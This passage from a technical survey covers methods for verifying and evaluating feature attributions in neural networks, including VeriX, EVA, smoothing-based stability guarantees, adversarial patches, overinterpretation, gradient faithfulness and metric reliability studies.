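According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods for the unrestricted definition could handle networks with about 20 ReLU units. They added a radius and used an existing verifier, Marabou, to explain 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. They used radii of 0.05 and 0.1 and allowed up to 4,800 seconds for each query. The larger radius took longer because the verifier had more altered inputs to rule out.

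VeriX applies the same algorithm to images. It computes a leave-one-out attribution by setting each pixel to zero or inverting it, then tests the least sensitive pixels first. A poor order can make the final set larger, but the set is always sufficient. On MNIST, the average set had 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. For each pixel that VeriX has to fix, a complete verifier also returns an altered image that flips the decision.

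Bassan and colleagues speed up the verification by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike over the allowed changes and replace them with a range that covers them all. The reduced network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so a set sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original.

If the ranges overlap, the algorithm takes an input that seems to flip the decision and runs it through the original network. If the decision flips there too, the feature has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries again with a larger version of the network, starting at 10% of the neurons and adding 10% at a time. In the paper's small example, fixing feature 3 alone is sufficient, but merging three neurons gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. Merging only two gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap,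 so the decision cannot change.

These are the main results for both methods. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs, and the radius is the largest change to any pixel.

| Method and dataset | Network | Radius | Pixels fixed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, MNIST | 2 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| VeriX, GTSRB | 2 small convolutional layers, 1 layer of 20 neurons | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
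| Bassan and colleagues, MNIST | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | stopped at 100 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional layers, layers of 128 and 64 neurons | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | stopped at 1,000 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, GTSRB | 2 convolutional layers, 1 layer of 128 neurons | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | stopped at 10,000 s |

With the same time limits, the basic algorithm on the full network left 409, 449 and 502 pixels fixed on the three datasets that Bassan and colleagues used. Without a limit, both approaches reach the same set, but merging reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB.

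The VeriX sets for MNIST include parts of the black background as well as the strokes, as the adversarial tests of Hsieh and colleagues would suggest. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The explanations marked the centre line and, in some images, a region at the bottom where no line was visible. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network must detect the absence of a line as well as its presence.

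Both teams compared their sets with those from Anchors, which tests only a sample of possible changes. Wu and colleagues overlaid each anchor on up to 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37% of the MNIST anchors and 15% of the traffic-sign anchors. This comparison favours VeriX, because its guarantee covers changes of 5% or 0.5% per pixel, not a whole new background. Bassan and colleagues tested anchors against their own definition of sufficiency within a radius, and found that 25% met it on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 figure is low partly because of the network, for which they chose a tiny radius after finding that it was not very robust.

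The certified radii are also small compared with the distances in the attack results. The VeriX proof lets each free pixel change by up to 0.05. This covers every change to those pixels with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05, so it certifies that Robustness-S̄_r is above 0.05. The attack of Hsieh and colleagues found an average distance of about 2.45 for Greedy-AS on a different MNIST network. The VeriX proof also covers some much longer changes, such as moving all 603 free pixels by 0.05, which gives a length of about 1.23, but it doesn't cover a change of 0.06 to a single pixel.

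### Certified bounds as attribution scores

EVA, the method of Fel and colleagues, uses proven limits to score features instead of sorting them into two sets. Let B be the set of allowed changes, and let B_u be those that leave a group of pixels u alone. For the predicted class c, the adversarial overlap is the largest lead that any other class can gain:

AO(x, B) = max over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)

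A verifier supplies an upper limit on this number by subtracting the lowest possible score of class c from the highest possible score of any other class. If the limit is negative, no allowed change can flip the decision. EVA scores u by how much the limit drops when u stays fixed:

EVA(u) = limit on AO(x, B) − limit on AO(x, B_u)

The limits account for every allowed change, but the score is the difference between two limits and does not bound the true drop. Suppose the true overlap is 1.0 with every pixel free and 0.4 with u fixed, a drop of 0.6. If the limits are 1.2 and 1.1, EVA's score is only 0.1.

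Fel and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a far larger radius than those above. Even their tightest verifier gave an average limit of 1.55 on MNIST when every pixel could change, and a positive limit doesn't show whether the decision would change. A high score for one group of pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that the low-scored groups cannot change the decision.

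EVA is much faster than searching for attacks. It produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds on MNIST and 12.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, while Greedy-AS took 335 and 4,618 seconds. Tighter verifiers mostly gave better maps. Switching from the loosest of four verifiers to the tightest lowered the average limit from 4.58 to 1.55, improved the deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089, and raised the insertion score from 0.588 to 0.736. But a verifier with an average limit of 2.66 gave slightly worse deletion and insertion scores than the loosest one.

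On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues had to give up the guarantee. They sampled changes to the image, recorded the range of each activation in the second-to-last layer, and ran a verifier only on the rest of the network. The true ranges may be wider than the sampled ones. Even with this shortcut, 100 explanations took 6,454 seconds.

### Guarantees for adding features back

Another kind of guarantee starts from an image that shows only the relevant set, with everything else masked. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls an explanation stable if restoring more features never changes the prediction. (Explanation stability, by contrast, concerns the attribution.) In one of the paper's examples, restoring a single patch changes the prediction. Full stability is hard to achieve, so the paper defines two weaker properties. An explanation is incrementally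 stable with radius r if restoring up to r features to the masked image does not change the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing up to r features outside the relevant set from the full image does not change the prediction.

Smoothing makes such guarantees possible by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier keeps each visible feature with probability λ, runs the original model on what remains, and averages the class probabilities over many random draws. Restoring one feature affects only the draws that keep it, which are a fraction λ of the total, so it can move each class's average by at most λ. If the predicted class leads by g, its lead after k features return is at least g − 2kλ. The prediction therefore holds as long as

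k < g / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.6, the guarantee covers any two features. Even a lead of 1 covers only three. Halving λ doubles the limit, but each draw then keeps half as many features, which can make the model's predictions worse. The argument doesn't require the draws to keep features independently, so a small fixed collection of masks can give the exact average. The main limitation is that the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model.

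*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead defines a stability rate, the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r removed features are restored at random. Sampling can estimate this rate for the original model. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random draws are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

Like the precision of an anchor, the rate can be high even when restoring one particular feature would flip the prediction.

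These guarantees cover only inputs whose features are either masked or at their original values, so they depend on what replaces a masked feature. They neither imply nor follow from a proof within a radius, which covers every value near the original but not the masked image, unless masking changes the image only slightly.

### Running time, size and radius

Limiting the proofs to changes within a set distance made them feasible, but they no longer cover larger changes. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, describes this as trading global validity for a local definition, and says that computing an explanation is then about as hard as deciding adversarial robustness, apart from the number of features. That number can be large. With an incomplete verifier, VeriX took 8.5 seconds per pixel on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, or about 2.4 hours for the whole image. At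 the same speed, a 224 × 224 pixel image would take almost five days.

Incomplete verifiers can save time but produce larger explanations. On the small MNIST network, the average VeriX explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, the explanation grew from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed. A pixel in one of these larger explanations may be there because changing it can flip the decision, or only because the verifier failed to prove that it can't.

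Newer methods deal with this problem. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller sets in less time than VeriX. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) changes the definition to allow for questions that a verifier can't settle, and arranges the features in a hierarchy. It found hundreds of decision-flipping inputs for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. But these were ReLU networks trained for provable robustness, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary ones.

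*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) removes the need for a testing order by using bounds to discard irrelevant features while progressively shrinking the set of allowed changes. It also estimates how far the resulting feature set could be from a truly minimal one. Attacks help with this estimate because a successful attack after freeing one more feature proves that the feature has to stay. The paper reports smaller feature sets and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium and large networks.

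The number of queries can fall sharply if the model has a simple structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature, and reduces the number of queries from exponential or linear to logarithmic. Because features in such a model don't interact, a program can calculate how far each one could push the output toward a different decision, sort the features by that amount, and use a binary search to find how many can vary without changing the decision. However, according to the paper, verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

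Even with faster verifiers, the choice of radius would remain open. Wu and colleagues varied the radius for one handwritten 0. At 1%, all the pixels could change without affecting the decision, so the minimal sufficient set was empty. This is a strong result about robustness, but it doesn't explain which pixels mattered. As the radius grew, fewer pixels could stay free. A count of fixed pixels therefore has little meaning without the radius, and the counts for VeriX and for Bassan and colleagues are not comparable. Wu and colleagues suggest a map showing how the set of irrelevant pixels shrinks as the radius grows, which leaves the choice of radius to the user.

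## Whether the assumption holds in trained networks

Proofs cover only small networks or small changes, so most of the evidence about low-ranked pixels in ordinary image classifiers comes from attacks, masking and retraining. Hsieh and colleagues use both a strong and a mild form of the assumption. They write in their introduction that adversarial changes to irrelevant features "should be ineffective", but their Assumption 1 is only that such changes have a weaker influence.

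The results in "Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis" rule out the strong form of the assumption for the networks tested, since each measured value of Robustness-S̄_r comes from an attack that flipped the decision by changing only "irrelevant" features. The results don't show how easily this happens in other networks, or whether it means the attribution was wrong.

### Changes confined to the background

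Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, replaced about 2% of an ImageNet photograph with a patch designed to make Inception v3, a convolutional network, predict a chosen class. They placed the patches near the corners, where they were unlikely to cover the main object. Patches designed for one photograph and one position, and allowed values outside the normal range for pixels, changed the label in 98% of attempts. Moving such a patch by one pixel restored the original label. They also designed patches with ordinary pixel values to work on many photographs, and these changed the label in 78.9% of attempts on 100 new photographs.

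The background can therefore determine the label even when the object is fully visible. This doesn't show that low-ranked pixels can, because Karmon and colleagues chose the positions without using an attribution map, and a faithful one may rank part of the background highly.

The changes were also large. A patch has 42 × 42 pixels with three colour values each, or 5,292 values. If the old and new values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average squared change per value would be 1/6, and the total change would have a Euclidean length of about √(5,292/6) ≈ 30. In the ImageNet experiments of Hsieh and colleagues, an average length of about 0.7 was enough when the attack could change all the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest. Robustness-S̄_r measures the effect of small changes to many pixels, rather than the effect of setting a few pixels to any value, as the patches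 do.

Karmon and colleagues then examined which parts of a patched photograph the gradient marks. They used the gradient to change the whole photograph step by step until the network returned to the original class. In some photographs, these steps changed both the patch and the object, the patch by a lot. In others, including one where the patch made the network predict "iPod", the steps left the patch almost untouched. They conclude that the network does not usually identify the patch as the main cause of the error.

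But restoring the 2% of pixels covered by the patch would bring back the original photograph and its label, so the patch certainly caused the error. The gradient steps changed the label in another way, partly or mostly through pixels outside the patch, so the easiest correction need not be in the pixels that caused the error.

*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) confines standard attacks to one region of an image, and cites work by Ozbulak and colleagues in which regional attacks made smaller changes overall. The changes were probably smaller because many attacks move every available pixel by a fixed step, and a region has fewer pixels to move. Confining an attack can't make the prediction easier to flip, because Robustness-S never falls when S shrinks.

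### How little freedom an attack needs

The theory of Fawzi and colleagues explains why an attack can do without most of the directions in which an image could change. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat, and let w be the direction that leads straight to it. An attack confined to a subspace S can use only the part of w that lies in S, written P_S w, so the smallest change that flips the decision grows by a factor of

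‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖

A random subspace with q of the d dimensions contains about q/d of the squared length of w, which gives the square-root law, √(d/q).

A curved boundary can bend away from the attack, so the theory also needs a limit on curvature. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. For an attack limited to 1% of the dimensions, the smallest ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. This radius is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three trained networks instead of measuring it. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes met.

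A perturbation can change a network's prediction even when it is limited to directions unrelated to the object in the image. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written at various positions and sizes. These combinations spanned about 1/228 of the input dimensions, but the researchers still found a change too faint to see that made the network predict "pineapple".

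An attribution's low-ranked pixels aren't a random subspace, so the square-root law doesn't apply to them directly. By the factor above, an attack on the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels would need a change ten times as large as an unrestricted attack only if those pixels contained just 1% of the squared length of w and the top 10% contained the other 99%. The rankings that Hsieh and colleagues tested on ImageNet seem far from this. The best of them, Greedy-AS, had an area for Robustness-S̄_r only 1.76 times that of a random order.

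### Sparse pixels that are enough for a confident prediction

Other experiments seem to support the assumption, since they show that a network can do without nearly all of an image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started from full CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly replaced whichever pixel lowered the network's confidence least with the average value. They kept the 5% of pixels that lasted longest. These are the percentage accuracies of networks trained on full images:

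| Network | Full images | 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the chosen 5% of pixels than about the full image. Four participants, who each classified 100 images showing only these scattered pixels, were right only 19.2% of the time on average, where guessing would give 10%.

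On ImageNet, Inception v3 stayed at least 90% confident with an average of only 9.1% of an image's pixels, and those pixels were concentrated near the borders. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that regions with no meaningful features provide a classifier with strong evidence for a class.

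Setting the other 95% of a CIFAR-10 image to the average value left most decisions unchanged. This supports the expectation about unimportant pixels for that replacement value, but it doesn't show that other changes to those pixels would be harmless. The remaining pixels may also contain other groups that are sufficient for the decision, since a second search method found different groups on the same dataset.

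The experiments also make it harder to interpret cases where changing the background flips the network's decision. If a network recognises pandas partly by the bamboo around them, a faithful map has to mark the bamboo. If changing the bamboo then flips the decision, that would be evidence for a map that marks it, even though the change is outside the panda.

But the network may not have relied on a sufficient group when it classified the full image. The search tries many groups and keeps the ones that happen to preserve the prediction, much as an adversarial attack looks for changes that overturn it. The groups also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

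Carter and colleagues argue that the groups contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on the 5% subsets reached accuracies of 92% to 95% on the matching test subsets. Part of this accuracy could come from the positions of the pixels, which may reveal the class because the search used the predicted class to choose them. Rong and colleagues found this kind of leak in retraining tests. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54%, but random positions contain no information about the class, so this comparison doesn't rule out a leak. Training a network on the positions alone would test for one.

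The image classifiers that Karmon, Fawzi and Carter used are all convolutional designs from 2016 or earlier. Vision transformers combine information across an image differently, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

### How much of the score comes from the network

If a network is easily fooled by changes anywhere in the input, even the best attribution will leave "irrelevant" pixels that can flip the decision. Kiourti and colleagues tested whether Robustness-S_r depends on both the network and the explanation. They trained two versions of each network, stopping the second after one or two passes through the data. The MNIST versions had accuracies of 99.1% and about 69%, and the CIFAR-10 versions had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. They report that Robustness-S_r was significantly lower for the well-trained versions, and argue that the metric depends heavily on how robust the network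 is.

They want a measure of explanation stability that doesn't depend on how well the network was trained. Hsieh and colleagues did not design Robustness-S_r to be such a measure.

Part of the criticism also applies to a measure of faithfulness. In the linear formula m/‖w_S‖, doubling the distance m to the threshold doubles the value for every set of features without making any attribution worse. Raw values therefore can't show that an explanation of one network is better than that of another. Dividing by the smallest change that reaches the threshold when all features can vary gives ‖w‖/‖w_S‖, which doesn't depend on m. For a deep network this correction is only approximate, and the attacks used to estimate both changes may not find the smallest ones.

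The criticism is weaker when the test is used to compare several attributions of the same network, because changing m alone doesn't change their order. Even if further training did change the order, this wouldn't show that the test is faulty, because a method can describe one network better than another, and a measure of faithfulness must be able to reflect that difference.

As an alternative, Kiourti and colleagues generate images that look like the original and get a similar score for the predicted class, then measure how much the attribution changes on average. This measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the well-trained and poorly trained networks. But a method that gives every image the same attribution would get a perfect score. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses the same example to distinguish stability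 from faithfulness, and adds that a faithful explanation of an unstable model must be unstable. In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation.

The slowness of Greedy-AS also limited the study. Kiourti and colleagues ran it with fewer samples than usual, so their results may understate how well it can perform, and they have no Robustness-S_r results for their chest X-rays. Most of the computing time probably goes into building the Greedy-AS explanations, since scoring an existing ranking at nine set sizes takes only nine searches for each criterion.

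### What gradients mark in standard and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training reduces a network's vulnerability by training it on attacked inputs. Shah and colleagues used it to find out when large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes. Their test, DiffROAR, keeps a fraction k of the pixels in every image, sets the rest to zero, and trains new networks on the result:

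DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k − accuracy with the bottom k

A positive value means the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the smallest. A random ranking gives an average of zero.

The values for standard networks with two hidden layers were positive on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but mostly no better than random on Fashion MNIST (images of clothing). The values for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet were negative whenever k was below 40%. Shah and colleagues got positive values for adversarially trained networks, and training against larger attacks increased them. These results use the absolute value of the gradient. Neither standard nor adversarially trained networks passed the test with signed gradients.

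DiffROAR has the same weaknesses as other retraining tests, including that the shape of the mask can leak information about the class. If gradients from adversarially trained networks trace an object's outline more clearly, the outline alone could raise the accuracy of a model retrained on the top-ranked pixels.

To avoid relying on retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted the pattern block as well as the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted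 only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradients of standard networks stopped marking the pattern in the bottom block.

They also studied a simpler case in which each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are 0. Standard networks had gradients of about the same size at all five positions where the nonzero number could appear. Networks trained against attacks that changed each number by up to 0.35 had large gradients only at the nonzero number's actual position.

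Two simple classifiers, which are not from the paper, show how this can happen. Suppose the third number is 1.

- Classifier A adds up the first five numbers and decides by the sign. An attack that lowers each by 0.35 takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the decision.
- Classifier B moves each number 0.35 closer to zero before adding, and treats anything smaller than 0.35 as zero. Its score starts at 0.65, and the same attack leaves it at 0.30, so the decision holds.

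A has a gradient of 1 at all five positions, while B has a gradient of 1 at the third and 0 at the others. The table shows their exact Robustness-S, with a score of zero counted as a flip.

| Positions free to change | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| The third, which contains the signal | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| One empty position | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four empty positions | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In A, flipping the decision takes a smaller change to the four empty positions than to the signal. In B it takes a larger change, as Hsieh and colleagues expect of a good relevant set. But changing the empty positions can still flip the decision in B, which is reasonable because writing −1 in one of them gives the classifier equally strong evidence for both classes.

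The same applies to photographs. If a network can recognise a thrush anywhere in an image, putting one in the sky behind a robin will change its output. So if changes can be of any size, the strong form of the assumption fails even for a network that works well.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network relies on features people recognise, either. Carter and colleagues found that sparse, unrecognisable groups of pixels were enough for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to make its prediction.

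### What "unimportant" claims

People can interpret the gradient's marking of the pattern block in BlockMNIST in two ways. On the first reading, a pixel is relevant if changing it can flip the decision. Drawing a digit in the pattern block could do that, so the gradient correctly marks the block, and an attribution that left it out would be wrong.

On the second reading, an attribution describes only what drove this prediction, not the effects of changes that were never made to the input. The square pattern contributed nothing, so marking it as important is a mistake. Shah and colleagues take this view. They concede that it seems natural for the gradient to reflect possible changes, but warn that a user looking for the most relevant regions of an image could mistake the pattern itself for evidence.

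The patched photographs of Karmon and colleagues also show how the two readings differ. With the original photograph as the reference, integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the patch. The plain gradient can highlight pixels outside the patch, because a small change to them may be enough to change the label again. The two results don't conflict, since integrated gradients explains how the error arose and the plain gradient shows one way to reverse it.

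Which reading fits depends on how a method computes its scores.

| Kind of attribution | What a low score or exclusion means | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change to this feature alone hardly affects the score | What could change the decision |
| Greedy-AS for Robustness-S̄_r | Fixing this feature does little to protect the decision | What could change the decision |
| Minimal sufficient set | No allowed change to the excluded features flips the decision | What could change the decision |
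| Leave-one-out | Replacing this feature hardly lowers the score | What drove this prediction |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP | This feature gets little of the credit for the difference from the reference output | What drove this prediction |

If a single allowed adversarial change to the excluded features flips the model's prediction, the remaining features are not a minimal sufficient set. The flip doesn't show that a gradient map is wrong, because many pixels with small gradients can have a large effect together. It also doesn't show that a low score from integrated gradients or SHAP is wrong, because such a score concerns the difference between two particular outputs or averages. The flip still matters to a user who takes a low score to mean that the pixel is safe to ignore.

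The first reading has difficulty with fragile networks. If almost any large group of pixels can flip the decision, almost every pixel belongs to some relevant group, and the word "relevant" no longer separates anything. The mild form of the assumption avoids this by speaking of a "weaker influence", but it doesn't specify what the influence should be weaker than. There are at least three possibilities:

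- Weaker than when every feature is free to change. This can't fail, because fixing features never makes a flip easier.
- Weaker than the influence of the important features. On ImageNet, this failed on average for all the rankings that Hsieh and colleagues tested.
- Weaker than when a random set of the same size is fixed. On ImageNet, this held clearly for the gradient but only barely for SHAP.

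Only the last comparison separates a ranking from chance while allowing for a fragile network.

The second reading has a different weakness, because what "drove" a prediction depends on the reference. An applicant's lack of missed payments drives an approval only if the reference applicant missed some. Someone defending an attribution could also dismiss any counterexample by saying the input never underwent that change. The claim is testable only if the evaluator states the reference and the allowed replacements before seeing the results.

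Some uses require the first reading. In the skin-disease example, skin tone can correctly receive an attribution of zero if the model would give the same diagnosis at the reference tone. An auditor looking for bias still needs to know whether some other tone would have changed the diagnosis.

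## How far the metrics agree, and how to choose among them

Metrics can rank the same attributions differently because they measure different things, such as necessity and sufficiency, or because their scores are erratic. More samples or a better procedure can make scores less erratic, but when two metrics measure different things, the evaluator has to choose between them.

### Consistency from image to image

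Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures the right thing and reliable if it gives consistent results. Nobody can check the validity of a saliency metric without knowing the correct maps, but checking its reliability only takes a comparison of scores. In the paper's analogy, the network is the test-taker, each attribution method is a test, and each image is an examiner who administers all the tests. The metric supplies the marks. They measured three kinds of reliability:

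- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between images and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency is high if two metrics agree about which of a method's maps are good.

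The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The attribution methods were the size of the gradient, the gradient times the input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network much as LRP does. An edge detector that ignores the network served as a baseline. One metric was AOPC, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels replaced, starting from either end of the ranking. The other was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. These are the values of alpha, with AOPC measured at 100 pixels:

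| Metric | Mean colour | Random colour | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colour, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

An alpha of 1 means that the order is the same for every image, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Even at 0.48, the orders differed between images 52% as much as they would by chance. Part of the agreement came from the edge detector, which this version of AOPC consistently ranked low.

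The average scores were much steadier, because each covers 10,000 images. A metric can therefore show which method is better on average without showing which gives the best map for a particular photograph. That may be enough for a developer choosing a method, but a clinician looking at a scan needs to know how good the map for that scan is.

The average scores still depended on the order in which pixels were replaced and on the replacement colour. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient times input scored worst. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition both give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas hardly changes the network's output.

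Negative scores also contributed to the result. Gradient times input and SHAP produce them, so the pixels that supposedly count against the class were removed first. Removing those pixels should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images it was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 0.8, both methods beat a random order.

The correlation between the two versions of AOPC ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, and Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the versions don't measure the same thing. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are perturbed first, but bad when the least relevant are. So if the correlations use the raw scores, as the paper's formula suggests, the positive correlation means that SHAP tended to do well in one version on the images where it did badly in the other. This is probably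 because some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are perturbed.

A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is at fault, because one attribution method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, and a perfect metric would then rank them differently on the two kinds of image. A high alpha doesn't prove that a metric is right either, since a metric that only rewarded smooth maps could rank the methods identically on every image. Tomsett and colleagues' results come from a single network. They present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong, and advise evaluators to repeat the checks on their own models.

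### Disturbing the metric on purpose

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics in situations where they can state in advance how the scores should behave. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. A metric's scores should hardly change if the noise is too weak to alter the prediction, and should get clearly worse if the noise is strong enough to overturn it.

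They measure each expectation in two ways. The first is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the noise. The second is the share of places in the ranking of attribution methods that stay the same, for weak noise, or the share of scores that get worse, for strong noise. To get the meta-consistency score, they subtract the p-value for strong noise from 1 and average the result with the other three values. A perfect score is 1.

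On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. The faithfulness correlation did barely better than a metric that returned random numbers, which would score about 0.46. The p-values of such a metric would average about 0.5, and strong noise would worsen half of its scores. The ImageNet test ranked three attribution methods, so a random ranking would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average. The average of these values is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.46. Under weak noise, the faithfulness correlation left only 33% to 34% of the ranks unchanged, while pixel flipping left 71% to 72% unchanged.

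By the same reasoning, most metrics cannot reach a score of 1. If weak noise makes a metric's scores vary without shifting them in either direction, the p-values again average about 0.5, and the best possible result is about 0.88.

The strong-noise test is harder to justify. An accurate explanation of a network with scrambled weights is still accurate, so there is no obvious reason for a faithfulness metric to score it lower. Pixel flipping records the score of the originally predicted class, and the noise has already changed that score, so the metric's result may change for that reason alone. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework tests reliability and can't establish validity.

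### Planting the answer in the data

Testing validity requires a network whose basis for its predictions is known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained such networks on photographs of easily confused bird species. They assigned the two labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them, and then altered part of every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignored the alteration would average 50% accuracy, so one with over 95% must be using it.

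Seventy of the 100 networks passed 95%. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall inside the altered region, but none of the five methods Zhou and colleagues tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where an even spread would give 40%. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues count the watermark's location as relevant in both classes, because a missing watermark is equally good evidence for the other class.

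This experiment tests attribution methods, but Zhou and colleagues also recommend calibrating new metrics on such data. An evaluator could use a metric to score two maps for the same network, one marking the altered region and the other an equally large region elsewhere. If the metric rated the second map better, the metric would be at fault. The white square planted by He and colleagues would work equally well.

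However, this test identifies only the region the network relies on. A network might recognise the watermark by a single letter, so the test can't show whether a metric ranks the pixels inside the region correctly. A metric that works on a network with one planted cue may also fail on a network that combines hundreds of cues.

### Scores on different scales

Even a reliable score can mislead if it tests two methods under different conditions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a sufficiency score for language models proposed by Zhao and Shan. The score keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and blanks it otherwise, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. It therefore keeps more of the text for a method that gives every word a high attribution.

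Their remedy is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the words. Suppose four words have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep one word on average. With α = ½ the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep 1.8 words on average, or a share of 0.45, and the words' ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

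The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Higher scores are better, but the two score columns have different scales. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, and value zeroing measures the effect of blanking a word's internal representation.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
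| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Random scores ranked second in the original test but last once every method kept the same share. This correction worked less well for the corresponding comprehensiveness score. On the SST-2 film reviews with another model, Mistral-7B, random scores beat all eight attribution methods.

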